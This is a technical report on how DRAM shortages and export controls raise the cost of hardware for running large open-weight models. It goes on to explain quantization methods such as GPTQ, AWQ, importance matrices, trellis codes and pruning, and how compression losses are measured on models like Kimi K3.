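The DRAM shortage has affected the price and availability of Apple's Mac Studio. When the M3 Ultra version went on sale in March 2025, upgrading from 96 GB to 512 GB of memory cost $4,000, which brought the price of the machine to $9,499. A year later, Apple withdrew the 512 GB option and raised the price of the 256 GB upgrade from $1,600 to $2,000, according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio 512GB RAM Option Disappears Amid Global DRAM Shortage*. By May, Apple had withdrawn the 256 GB option too. For several months, nobody could order a new Mac Studio with more than 96 GB.

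Apple brought back the 512 GB option on 28 October, for the M5 Ultra Mac Studio, with delivery in late November or early December (Miller (2026), in *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*). Upgrading from 96 GB to 512 GB now costs $15,500. TechRadar calculates this as $37.26 per added gigabyte, about 3.9 times the 2025 price of $9.62.

Apple does not publish what it pays for components, but the increase seems to be due more to scarcity than opportunism. Contract prices for DDR5, a different type of memory from the Mac's, rose about 5.5-fold over a similar period. The first 160 GB of the upgrade cost $25 per gigabyte and the last 256 GB cost about $45, which fits reports that the densest memory chips are the hardest to get.

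### Who owns such machines

Most people who play games on a PC could not load even a mid-sized open model onto their graphics card, although they have better graphics hardware than the general public. Valve, which runs the Steam game shop, surveys its users' computers every month. Throughout 2025, the most common amount of graphics memory was 8 GB, on about a third of the machines, and fewer than one in twenty had 24 GB or more. The survey is only a rough guide to who can run AI models, because Steam users choose whether to take part and some own a Mac or a PC with a lot of ordinary memory. It does suggest that the 32 GB card in the table is rare, and that the machines listed below it are rarer still.

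The shortage has probably slowed the spread of suitable hardware. Hale (2026) reports in *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent* that shipments fell by a fifth over 12 months, which means that fewer people are replacing old computers with better ones.

University researchers have access to better hardware, though often not enough of it. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use. About two thirds rated their satisfaction with it three out of five or lower, and only about one in ten could use H100s, then the leading accelerators. The sample is small and two years old, and the respondents were thinking mainly of training models. But a researcher who could borrow only one or two accelerators for a few days could not load a trillion-parameter model on them.

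Some of these researchers can use public computing centres. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, explains how to run a later member of the Kimi K2 family on one of the centre's servers with eight H200s. A scientist with an account there can use an open model of about a trillion parameters without buying hardware. The model occupies the whole server while it runs, so other users have to wait. Kimi K3 would need at least two such servers.

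A 512 GB Mac Studio costs 27% of the median US household income, which the Census Bureau put at $83,730 for 2024. That is a little over three months' income before tax. The 2025 version cost 11%, or about six weeks' income. In India, where the World Bank puts national income per person at roughly $2,700 a year, the current machine costs more than eight years' income, before import duties. Even in a rich country, buying one is comparable to buying a car, and the owner can run GLM-5.2 at 4 bits but none of the largest models at full size. An eight-accelerator server costs more than six years of the median US household's income.

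### Where the computing power is

Large AI systems are concentrated in a few countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 of them. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China had 15%. Companies owned 80% of that computing power, up from 40% in 2019, while the share owned by governments and universities fell. The exact shares are uncertain because the dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and Chinese operators disclose little.

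*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) found that the biggest cloud companies keep their accelerators in only about 30 countries, and the newest chips in fewer still. People elsewhere can usually rent an accelerator over the internet, so distance from a data centre does not by itself prevent them from running an open model, but they depend on foreign companies and the governments that regulate those companies.

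Chinese companies developed most of the largest open-weight models, but US export controls bar Nvidia from selling its best accelerators in China. Caijing reported that brokers selling smuggled B300 servers in Shenzhen asked 5.5 to 7 million yuan for one in April 2026, more than 15 million in September and more than 17 million (about $2.5 million) on 10 October. In November, the servers were on sale for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price (Ferreira 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*).

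These are asking prices in a market full of fraud. One broker in Caijing's report spent nearly two months looking for B300s without completing a sale, and another seller would sell one server only if the buyer also ordered eight for later delivery. It is much clearer that prices are rising than how high they are. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000.

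Chinese companies could once avoid the problem by renting accelerators in data centres abroad. The US Commerce Department blocked this with a new rule on 16 November 2026, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), an article in Taiwan's business press. Rents for B300s inside China have since risen by nearly 10%.

The same article reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese-made chips. Kimi K3 can already run on some of these. SGLang's documentation includes settings for four servers of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, although its developers have not finished verifying the settings. Chinese buyers can therefore get around the export controls to some extent, but the software for these chips is less mature.

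### Whether prices will come down

Computer hardware has generally become cheaper over several decades, and memory prices have fallen back after earlier shortages. A buyer who can't afford a machine today may be able to afford one in a few years.

The rule failed badly in 2025 and 2026. Counterpoint's average DRAM price for the third quarter of 2026 was $1.90 per gigabit, nearly double the roughly $1 that server memory cost at the peak of the last boom, in 2018. The two figures cover slightly different products, but prices were clearly above the 2018 peak. The B300 server and the Mac Studio also rose in price, as did the A100 in China, which would normally have been cheap by then.

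Faster hardware makes up for part of the price increase. The M5 Ultra reads memory 50% faster than the M3 Ultra, but the price of the 512 GB machine rose by 135%, so a dollar buys less speed and less memory than it did in 2025.

The largest models have grown in the meantime. In March 2025, the largest prominent open-weight model was DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters. It took up 377 GB at 4.5 bits per weight and fit on a $9,499 Mac Studio. Kimi K3, now among the largest open models, takes up about 1.56 TB in its released form. Holding it in memory would take four 512 GB Mac Studios, which would cost $89,196. The price of enough desktop memory for one of the largest open models therefore rose more than ninefold in about 20 months. Much smaller models have caught up with V3, however, so someone content with its capability now needs less memory.

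Suppliers and forecasters mostly expect further increases. The research firm TrendForce, cited in TechRadar's November market survey, predicted that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise another 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026 and faster in the first quarter of 2027. Memory makers expect tight supply into 2028 and beyond. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's biggest customers have heard that servers with its AI chips will cost over 15% more from early 2027. Microsoft's Xbox division, explaining its own price rise, said it expected console memory and storage costs to double again by autumn 2027. Companies that have just raised prices have a reason to blame their suppliers, but independent analysts also expect increases.

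There are a few signs that prices may stop rising. Counterpoint says that the increases have slowed since the first half of 2026, and the price of a standard flash memory chip used in disks held steady in October after rising for 21 months in a row. Peter Shu, chairman of the memory company Transcend, expects prices to level off but sees little chance of a fall. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has raised its share of global DRAM revenue by six percentage points in a year, to 10%, and may eventually add enough supply to push prices down. 方 reports that in the United States, where accelerators are easier to get, the hourly rent of a B300 fell by about 7% between October and late November, though this doesn't directly benefit owners of home machines.

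The main disagreement is whether the memory industry's boom-and-bust cycle will return. Memory makers used to overbuild during a shortage, and the surplus then made memory cheap for everybody. Burke and colleagues argue that the long-term contracts are meant to end this pattern, since manufacturers now know years ahead how much they will sell. Samsung has told investors that it hopes such contracts will make its business steadier. But the contracts last only three to five years, and if demand for AI computing fell sharply, the big customers would have little reason to renew on the same terms.

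Hardware buyers can't count on prices quickly returning to 2025 levels. Even if Apple halved what it charges for additional memory, the upgrade to 512 GB would still cost nearly twice as much as in March 2025.

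## How quantization makes a model smaller

Memory will probably stay expensive for some time, so the cheaper way to run a large model is to reduce the memory it needs. Quantization does this by storing each weight as a position on a short list of permitted values. A shorter list makes the file smaller but moves each weight further from its trained value. Most methods accept this error and try to confine it to places where it does little harm.

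### Rounding to a grid

BF16, the usual 16-bit format, has about 65,000 codes, while a 4-bit format has 16. Quantization software therefore rounds the weights to an evenly spaced grid. It chooses a scale, the distance between neighbouring grid points, then divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result to a whole number. The file stores the whole numbers and one shared copy of the scale. When the model runs, the computer multiplies each whole number by the scale to get an approximate weight back.

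The weights 0.9, −0.35, 0.12, −0.72, 0.05, 0.48, −0.18 and 0.31 can be quantized to a 4-bit grid that runs from −7 to 7. Mapping the largest weight to 7 requires a scale of 0.9 ÷ 7, or about 0.129. A 2-bit grid has only the points −1, 0 and 1, so its scale is 0.9.

| Original weight | 4-bit code | Restored from 4 bits | 2-bit code | Restored from 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 0.900 | 1 | 0.9 |
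| −0.35 | −3 | −0.386 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.129 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.72 | −6 | −0.771 | −1 | −0.9 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.48 | 4 | 0.514 | 1 | 0.9 |
| −0.18 | −1 | −0.129 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 2 | 0.257 | 0 | 0 |

At 4 bits, every weight stays within about 0.05 of its original value. At 2 bits, five of the eight weights become zero, and the weight of 0.48 nearly doubles. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the original and quantized weights, rises from about 0.0016 to about 0.060.

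Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, gives the standard estimate of rounding error. A weight can fall anywhere between two grid points, so its error is about equally likely to be anything up to half a step in either direction, where a step is the gap between grid points. The mean squared error is then the step squared, divided by 12. Each added bit doubles the number of grid points and halves the step, which cuts the mean squared error about fourfold.

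By that rule, going from 4 bits to 2 should multiply the error by 16, but in the example it multiplies it by about 36. The symmetric grid leaves one code unused, which hardly matters when there are 16 codes but removes a quarter of them when there are four. A 3-bit grid from −3 to 3 gives an error of 0.0078, so the step from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the error by about 5 and the step from 3 to 2 by nearly 8. The fourfold rule works well down to about 4 bits, but below that it underestimates how much the error grows for simple grids.

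### Small groups with their own scales

The largest weight in a group sets the scale for all the others. If the eight weights above shared a scale with a single weight of 3.6, the 4-bit step would grow from 0.13 to 0.51, and all eight would round to −1, 0, 1 or 2. A layer can have millions of weights, a few of them much larger than the rest, so using one scale for the whole layer would make most of its weights much less accurate. Using small groups limits this loss of accuracy to the weights that share a group with an unusually large one.

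Each scale takes up space, however. The program llama.cpp, which many people use to run compressed models at home, stores them in a file format called GGUF. Its older quantization formats give each block of 32 weights its own 16-bit scale, so the 4-bit version, Q4_0, uses 4.5 bits per weight (4 + 16 ÷ 32). With a scale for every eight weights, it would use 6 bits.

Another old format, Q4_1, also stores the lowest value in each block. This helps when the weights aren't centered on zero. If they all lie between 0.2 and 0.8, a symmetric grid wastes half its points on negative numbers, while a grid that starts at 0.2 can use all its points. Storing the extra value raises the size to 5 bits per weight.

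The newer "K" formats store both a scale and a minimum in the space Q4_0 uses for a scale alone, because they round these numbers as well as the weights. According to *block_Q4_K*, documentation from the AI software company Modular, a 4-bit block contains 128 bytes of weights, 12 bytes of 6-bit scales and minimums, and one 16-bit scale and one 16-bit minimum for the whole block. The 128 bytes hold 256 weights, and the 12 bytes hold a scale and a minimum for each of eight groups of 32 weights. The total is 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight, the same as Q4_0.

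A finished file averages more bits per weight than its main format uses, because the presets store some layers in finer formats. The manual for llama.cpp's compression tool, *quantize*, lists 4.89 bits per weight for a Q4_K_M version of Llama 3.1 8B and 3.16 for a Q2_K version. The most compressed preset, IQ1_S, averages 2.0 bits.

In the manual's speed tests, Llama 3.1 8B generated 29 tokens per second at 16 bits per weight and 72 in Q4_K_M, with a file less than a third of the size. IQ2_XXS, at 2.38 bits, halves the file again but reached only 80 tokens per second, probably because its more densely packed weights take more arithmetic to unpack. Below about 4 bits, the main reason to compress a model further is to fit it in memory.

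### Correcting later weights for earlier errors

Rounding each weight to the nearest grid point keeps it as close as possible to its original value, but the model's response depends on each layer's output. A layer multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the products, so the rounding errors in two weights can cancel or reinforce each other.

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, use this to choose better roundings. GPTQ runs some sample text through the model and records the inputs that reach each layer. It then looks for the rounded weights Ŵ that minimise the squared error in the layer's output:

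‖WX − ŴX‖²

GPTQ rounds the weights that multiply one input, then shifts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset as much of the rounding error as possible. How much it shifts each weight depends on how closely that weight's input rises and falls with the input whose weights were just rounded, in the recorded data.

Suppose the weights −0.72 and 0.05 from the example are always multiplied by the same input. Only their sum, −0.67, then affects the output. Plain 4-bit rounding turns the pair into −0.771 and 0, so the sum is 0.101 too low. GPTQ also rounds −0.72 to −0.771, but it adds the 0.051 difference to the second weight before rounding it. The second weight becomes 0.101, which rounds to 0.129. The new sum is −0.643, which is 0.027 too high. The second weight ends up further from its original value than under plain rounding, but the error in the sum is just over a quarter as large.

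An earlier method worked in much the same way but chose the best weight to round next separately for each row of the weight matrix. It took about an hour for an image model with 25 million parameters, and its running time grew so steeply with layer size that it was impractical for models with billions of parameters. Frantar and colleagues found that the order hardly matters, so GPTQ uses one fixed order for every row and shares most of the calculation between rows. It compressed models with about 175 billion parameters in roughly four hours on one accelerator.

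### Protecting weights that meet large activations

The numbers that pass between layers are called activations. An error in a weight does more harm when the weight is multiplied by a large activation than by a small one. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AWQ* by rounding the weights of OPT-6.7B, an older language model, to 3 bits. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a test text better. Rounding all the weights raised it from 10.9 to 23.5. Keeping 16 bits for the 1% of weights multiplied by the largest activations lowered it to 11.4, while keeping 16 bits for the largest 1% of weights lowered it only to 22.4.

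Hardware handles a mixture of 16-bit and 3-bit weights within one layer poorly, so AWQ gets a similar effect by rescaling. It multiplies the important weights by some factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. This leaves the product unchanged but divides the rounding error by that factor. In the 4-bit example, 0.05 rounds to 0. If it is first doubled to 0.10, it rounds to 0.129, and halving the input makes it act like a weight of 0.064, which reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.014. The largest weight in the group is still 0.9, so the grid stays the same for the other weights.

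Making the factor too large does harm. In tests on OPT-6.7B, quadrupling the important weights instead of doubling them raised perplexity from 11.9 to 12.4. With a factor of 4, the enlarged weights became the largest in about a fifth of the groups, which made the grid coarser for the other weights in those groups. AWQ therefore searches for factors that protect the important weights without making the grid too coarse for the rest. It minimises the same output error as GPTQ, but by adjusting the factors instead of individual roundings. It searches over one setting per layer, which ranges from no rescaling to factors proportional to the average activation.

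Lin and colleagues argue that this simplicity is an advantage. GPTQ fits a very large number of roundings to a small sample of text, so it may fit the peculiarities of that sample and do worse on other text. AWQ fits very little to its sample, so the choice of sample matters less.

### Calibration data and the importance matrix

The sample text that supplies the recorded activations is called calibration data. Makers of GGUF files usually summarise it in an importance matrix. According to its documentation, llama.cpp's tool runs the model on a text file and adds up the squares of the activations that each group of weights meets. The compression tool then uses these sums as importance scores. vLLM's *iMatrix Importance-Weighted Quantization* gives the formula for its version of the method, which picks the scale for each group of weights that minimises:

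sum of importance × |rounded weight − original weight|^p

With p = 2, this estimates the squared error in the output, because if a weight has an error e and is multiplied by an activation x, the output changes by e × x. The estimate is simpler than GPTQ's because it ignores correlations between inputs.

The 2-bit example shows what the importance scores do. If all eight weights matter equally, a scale of 0.55 is better than 0.9. It rounds the 0.9 weight down to 0.55 but fits the middling weights better, cutting the mean squared error from 0.060 to 0.038. But if the 0.9 weight is ten times as important as the others, the 0.9 scale gives only about a third of the weighted error of the 0.55 scale. Without the importance scores, the software would still choose 0.55 and round down the most important weight.

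vLLM's developers compared the methods on Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits, with groups of 128 weights:

| Method | What it minimises | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | 6.24 |
| Plain rounding | Each weight's own rounding error, on a grid set by the extreme weights | 6.96 |
| GPTQ | Output error of the layer, by adjusting later weights | 6.92 |
| AWQ | Output error of the layer, by rescaling weights and inputs | 6.89 |
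| Importance matrix | Rounding error weighted by squared activations, by choosing scales | 6.85 |
| GPTQ with importance matrix | Both of the above | 6.83 |

The differences are small, and the best combination recovers less than a fifth of what plain rounding lost. In Lin and colleagues' 3-bit tests on OPT, careful methods recovered nearly all of the loss. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because OPT is an older model that plain rounding damages unusually badly, but careful methods probably matter more as the number of bits falls.

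Mixture-of-experts models need more calibration data because each expert sees only the tokens that the router sends to it. *CurveTQ* (Ding, Wang et al., 2026) used 128 passages of web text with 2,048 tokens each, about 262,000 tokens in all. In a model that picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, each expert gets a few thousand of these. This was often too few to show how an expert's inputs vary together, and the paper's error-weighting then had little effect. The same text would give each of Kimi K3's experts about 4,700 tokens on average, and the least used experts far fewer.

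### More bits for sensitive parts

Some layers tolerate rounding much better than others. Suppose that two layers of equal size, both stored at 3 bits per weight, add 8 units and 1 unit of error to the model's output. Storing the first at 4 bits and the second at 2 changes the errors to about 2 and 4 units, by the fourfold rule. The total error falls from 9 units to about 6, and the file stays the same size. Mixed precision shifts bits between layers in this way throughout the model.

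llama.cpp's presets do it by fixed recipes, and its compression tool also lets users set the format for any part of the model by name. Qwen's documentation advises that a suitable mixture gives much lower error for a slight increase in bits per weight. Unsloth uses mixtures throughout its compressed versions of Kimi K3 and reports that another maker's larger "1-bit" file predicts text far worse than its own smaller one.

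If the sensitive parts are protected, they take up a larger share of the file as the rest shrinks. Kimi K3's 72 GB of attention weights make up under 5% of the released model but would be 12% of Unsloth's smallest file if the company left them untouched.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the software can also use a different number of bits for each expert. Chowdhury, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, argue for giving more bits to experts that learn rarer features. This is almost the opposite of the obvious approach, which gives more bits to the experts that the router picks most often. In a simplified two-layer model, they prove that experts that learn rarer features produce weaker activations, so a given amount of rounding noise is more likely to drown them out.

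They identify these experts by the size of the numbers that the router uses to score each one. Training changes this size least for the experts with rare specialities. Their method sorts the experts by this measure, moves up the 4–5% whose weights are spread unusually widely, and gives more bits to the experts at the top of the list. For an average of 2.5 bits, a quarter of the experts could have 4 bits and the rest 2. On the model Mixtral, this was about as accurate as existing expert-by-expert methods, and assigning the bits took almost no computation. But Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, and nobody has yet shown that the measure works for 896.

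### Rotations and trellis codes

Multiplying each weight matrix by a random rotation matrix spreads out the outliers, because it mixes the weights together without changing their overall size. For example, rotating the pair 0.9 and 0.05 by 45 degrees gives 0.67 and 0.60. The largest value is now smaller, so the grid can be finer. When the model runs, the computer applies the matching rotation to the layer's inputs, and the two rotations cancel out. *QTIP* (Tseng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a fast type of rotation that makes the weights of any layer look almost like random draws from a bell curve, so one code designed for bell-curve data suits every layer.

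Another way to improve on a simple grid is vector quantization, which rounds several weights together by matching each group to the nearest entry in a shared list. At 2 bits per weight, the list needs 65,536 entries for groups of eight and more than four billion for groups of 16. The processor looks up entries constantly as the model runs, so the list must fit in its small, fast cache, which limits groups to about eight weights.

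Trellis codes avoid the long list by making each weight's value depend on the bits of the weights before it. Tseng and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny code that spends one bit per weight. The decoder reads two neighbouring bits at a time, with 00 standing for 0.5, 01 for 0.1, 10 for 0.8 and 11 for 0.3. The string 0010110 then decodes to 0.5, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8. An ordinary 1-bit code could use only two values, while this one uses four. However, consecutive values have to share a bit, so 0.1 (01) can be followed only by 0.8 (10) or 0.3 (11).

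QTIP works the same way with 2 bits per weight and a window of 16 bits, which gives 65,536 possible values. The processor calculates each value from the bits, so it doesn't need a stored list. The slow step happens only during compression, when the Viterbi algorithm finds the string of bits that minimises the total squared error over 256 weights at a time. It doesn't have to try every string, because at each step it keeps only the best one so far that ends in each possible window.

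On bell-curve data at 2 bits per weight, the best code that rounds each weight separately has a mean squared error of 0.118. Rounding weights in groups of eight, using a list of allowed combinations, reduces that to 0.089, and QTIP's trellis code reduces it to 0.069. The theoretical minimum for any code is 0.063. By the fourfold rule, rounding each weight separately would take about 0.4 more bits per weight to match QTIP's error, or around 140 GB more on a model of Kimi K3's size. Reaching the theoretical minimum would save less than another 0.1 bits per weight.

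Ding and colleagues question whether the rotation is necessary, because it evens out the differences in importance between inputs that an importance-weighted search can exploit. They skipped the rotation and had the trellis search minimise an importance-weighted error instead. On three models, this came within about one percentage point of the rotated version's accuracy. Their complete method, built on this search, beat two rotation-based trellis methods by 1 to 3 points at 2 bits on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It also ran faster because there was no rotation to undo.

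They also tested a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, which they believe was the first such model to use trellis codes. Their paper appeared in October 2026, so there is no evidence yet about these codes on models with trillions of parameters.

### Counting only the tokens the model writes

*NariQ* (Kim, 2026) starts from the idea that if the best codes are already close to the theoretical limit, further gains have to come from elsewhere. The recipe, which the company Nari Labs published in November 2026 for agents working on long tasks, keeps the standard rotations and trellis code but changes which errors count and how it allocates bits.

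Most methods calibrate on short pieces of web text and treat every token alike. But the text an agent works with is largely file contents and program output, which the model has to read but never write. If every token counted equally, much of the calibration would go toward predicting text that the agent's tools supply.

NariQ therefore uses recordings of the original model working as an agent and counts errors only at the tokens that model wrote. The compressed model still reads the whole recording. At each counted token, NariQ compares the probabilities the two models give to every possible next token, using KL divergence, a standard measure that is zero when the probabilities are identical. NariQ minimises the average of these values.

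The next step is to divide the bits among the weight matrices, or modules, which requires estimating how much harm rounding does in each. The software compresses the whole model with a trial division of the bits, calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the total error, and uses the results to estimate how much error each module contributes. The calculation works because a module's rounding errors at 3 bits are almost unrelated to its errors at 2, 4 or 5 bits. A single estimate is noisy, so Kim combines estimates from several trial divisions.

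The software then uses the fourfold rule to predict the error at other numbers of bits. Quantizing a module to 2 bits should do about 3.9 times as much harm as quantizing it to 3. From these predictions, it picks a number of bits for each module that minimises the total harm while keeping the file within its size limit.

The predictions fail at 1 bit. In a file averaging 2 bits, the software had quantized 12 modules to 1 bit. Raising them to 2 bits cut the error by 7.2%, far more than predicted, and added only about 0.02 bits per weight to the average. Kim therefore set a minimum of 2 bits for every such module. In the last layer, which scores each token in the vocabulary, the software sorts the tokens into 16 bands by how likely the model is to use them and gives the likelier bands more bits, because only about 13% of the vocabulary appeared in text the model wrote during calibration.

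Finally, NariQ adjusts the scales, this time on a mixture of 70% coding sessions and 30% general answers. An earlier 2-bit file that Kim tuned on coding alone scored badly on competition mathematics, and adding general text raised that score by nearly nine percentage points. A model can evidently lose abilities that its calibration data doesn't cover.

Switching from a simple grid to trellis coding cut the error in agent sessions 3.2-fold, and Kim's later changes cut it another 2.7-fold. It is unclear how much of the second reduction came from counting only the model's own tokens, because Kim added a safety margin to the bit allocation at the same step. The finished files at 2.5 and 3 bits performed about as well as the original on long-horizon agentic tasks. Kim tried the recipe only on Qwen3.8-27B, which is about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3. Applying it to Kimi K3 would mean estimating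 the harm separately for some 82,000 experts, many of which would process little calibration text.

### Quantization during training

All the methods so far start from a finished model. Quantization-aware training instead uses rounded weights while the model is still being trained. It keeps an unrounded copy of each weight but makes predictions with the rounded version. Rounding interferes with normal training because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value, and so the model's predictions, unchanged. The standard solution is to ignore the rounding when calculating how to adjust the weights. Small changes then add up in the unrounded copy until the weight rounds to the next grid point.

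This approach minimises the training error with the rounding included, so the other weights can adjust to make up for what is lost to rounding. *BCJR-QAT* (2026) extends it to trellis codes by replacing the discrete choice of a bit string with a smooth approximation that training can adjust.

According to Frantar and colleagues, post-training methods need a few thousand text samples and a few hours of computing, while retraining a model with billions of parameters is extremely expensive. In practice, usually only the developer can retrain the largest models.

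The released experts in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 use MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Its non-negative values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, which are closest together near zero, where most weights lie. Each block of 32 weights also shares an 8-bit scale, which brings storage to 4.25 bits per weight, a little below the average of 4.5 for the whole release.

Anyone who compresses Kimi K3 further therefore starts at the size per weight where most people stop compressing other models. The table compares the saving relative to a 16-bit release with the saving relative to Kimi K3's release, at the same final size per weight.

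| Average bits per weight | Saving from a 16-bit release | Saving from Kimi K3's release |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 72% | none |
| 3 | 81% | 33% |
| 2 | 88% | 55% |
| 1.7 | 89% | 62% |

The last row matches Unsloth's 594 GB file. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 at 16 bits per weight, and Cyrus puts its smallest version at about 223 GB. That is 85% smaller than the original but still averages 2.4 bits per weight. Kimi K3's smallest file has lower precision, but its percentage saving is smaller.

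The labels on Kimi K3's files can also be misleading. Unsloth's "8-bit" version is an exact copy of the release and is only 50 GB larger than the "4-bit" one. Both keep the experts in 4 bits, because storing them in 8 would double their size without making them more accurate. The "4-bit" version is smaller mainly because Unsloth rounded some of the other parts from 16 bits to 8.

llama.cpp's manual warns that compressing an already compressed model can severely reduce quality compared with starting from 16 or 32 bits. With most models, the answer is to go back to the 16-bit original. Moonshot AI published no such version of Kimi K3, so the 4-bit release is the best starting point that anyone outside the company has.

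### Removing experts

Pruning shrinks a mixture-of-experts model by deleting some of its experts. The rest keep their existing precision, so people often combine pruning with quantization. A method called REAP scores each expert on calibration text by how much weight the router gives it and how large its output is, then removes the lowest scorers. A version of GLM-5.2 pruned this way keeps 168 of the 256 experts in each layer, which cuts the model from 753 to 504 billion parameters. Its 4-bit file is about 325 GB, compared with about 475 GB for the full model in a similar format. Cyrus cautions against treating the pruned and full models as equal. The pruned model's published score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is 70.5%, well below the 82.7% that Unsloth lists for the full model, though the test set-ups differed. Chowdhury and colleagues note that pruning works less well on complex tasks, which need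 a wider range of experts. Pruning may also remove an expert with a rare speciality because that speciality hardly appears in the calibration text, whereas storing the expert in too few bits would only make it less precise.

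## How much capability is lost at each level of compression

Down to about 4 bits per weight, compressed models solve nearly as many tasks as the originals in most published tests. Below that, the loss depends on how long the task is and how carefully the model was compressed. At 3 bits, a model can keep its score on competition mathematics but fail more than a third of the long programming tasks it could finish before. For the very largest models, almost all the published evidence is about next-token prediction, which is a poor guide to whether the compressed model can still complete tasks.

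### What each measure can hide

Makers of compressed files usually rate them by prediction because it costs far less than having the model work through benchmark tasks. For perplexity, the software runs a text through the model and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability of the actual next token

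A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Because perplexity is based on an average over tokens, a compressed model that predicts common words better and rare ones worse than the original may have the same score.

The result also depends on the test text. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity of 7.32 on the Wikipedia articles that Kurt used can't be compared with Kimi K3's 1.46 on Unsloth's test text. Calibrating a file on the same kind of text used to test it can also make the file look better than it is. Unsloth's *Dynamic 3.0 GGUFs* reports that files calibrated on Wikipedia get better perplexity on Wikipedia, which is what most test sets contain.

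KL divergence, which NariQ minimises, covers every possible next token, so gains on one cannot cancel losses on another:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the compressed model's. Makers of compressed models report the average over many positions in a text. This average detects more changes than perplexity does, but a value of 0.5 doesn't show whether a model can still write a working program.

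Top-1 agreement is the easiest measure to understand. It is the share of positions where both models have the same most likely next token. It ignores how close the contest was, as two invented positions show:

| Original model | Compressed model | Same top token? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "because" 50%, "since" 40% | "because" 40%, "since" 50% | No | 0.02 |
| "file" 95%, "folder" 4% | "file" 55%, "folder" 44% | Yes | 0.42 |

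Agreement counts the harmless swap of "because" and "since" as an error, but it counts the other position as a success even though the compressed model would now write "folder" nearly half the time. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang et al., 2025) looked beyond the top-ranked token and found that compression disturbs the order of the top three tokens more than the order of the top ten. A model usually writes one of its top few tokens.

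Agreement also doesn't measure how differences build up. In the test, both models read the same text before each prediction. In use, the compressed model continues from its own output, so one different token can lead to a different sentence. Unsloth therefore added a longer test for Qwen3.8-27B, which compares each version's replies to 300 prompts with the original's. Each reply is 32 tokens long, and the model always chooses its most likely token. One heavily compressed file agreed with the original on 77% of single tokens but matched it only 8% of the time over 32 tokens.

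If disagreements were spread evenly, the match over 32 tokens would be about 0.02% (0.77 to the power of 32). The real figure is higher because most tokens are easy to predict and the disagreements cluster where several tokens are plausible.

Benchmark scores are closest to what a user cares about, but they can hide changes too. *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, a paper Unsloth cites, describes "flips", which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If compression flips 50 answers in each direction, the score stays the same even though 100 answers have changed. Faulty test software can also distort scores. Unsloth found that it could give Llama 3.1 8B 35% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when the model should score about 68%. That error is larger than any loss from moderate compression.

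### Kimi K3's published figures

Unsloth measured its Kimi K3 files against Moonshot AI's release, which already averages about 4.5 bits per weight. The last three rows of the table come from Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, which gives results for three even smaller formats of an unnamed large model. That model is almost certainly Kimi K3, because the first file listed there has the same size, perplexity and KL divergence as the 594 GB Kimi K3 file.

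| File size | Bits per weight | Perplexity | Mean KL divergence | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 GB | 4.5 | 1.46 | reference | reference |
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 1.74 | 0.18 | 90.4% |
| 711 GB | 2.0 | 2.13 | 0.38 | 84.1% |
| 649 GB | 1.9 | 2.36 | 0.48 | 81.2% |
| 594 GB | 1.7 | 2.58 | 0.56 | 78.9% |
| 551 GB | 1.6 | 2.93 | 0.69 | 75.7% |
| 509 GB | 1.5 | 3.54 | 0.88 | 71.3% |
| 466 GB | 1.3 | 4.49 | 1.11 | 66.3% |

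A perplexity of 1.46 means that the full-size model gave the correct token a typical probability of 69%. With the 594 GB file, that probability falls to 39%.

Each gigabyte saved loses more agreement with the original model as the file shrinks. Going from 861 to 594 GB loses about 4 points of agreement per 100 GB saved, and going from 594 to 466 GB loses about 10 per 100 GB. Meta's 493 GB model is too big for a single 512 GB Mac Studio, so only the smallest Kimi K3 file has much chance of fitting on one, and it differs from the original on a third of all tokens.

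The perplexity and KL columns are in effect one piece of evidence. The natural logarithm of the ratio between two perplexities is the average drop in log probability. For the 594 GB file, this is 0.57, almost the same as the KL divergence of 0.56. The two values match about as closely for the other files.

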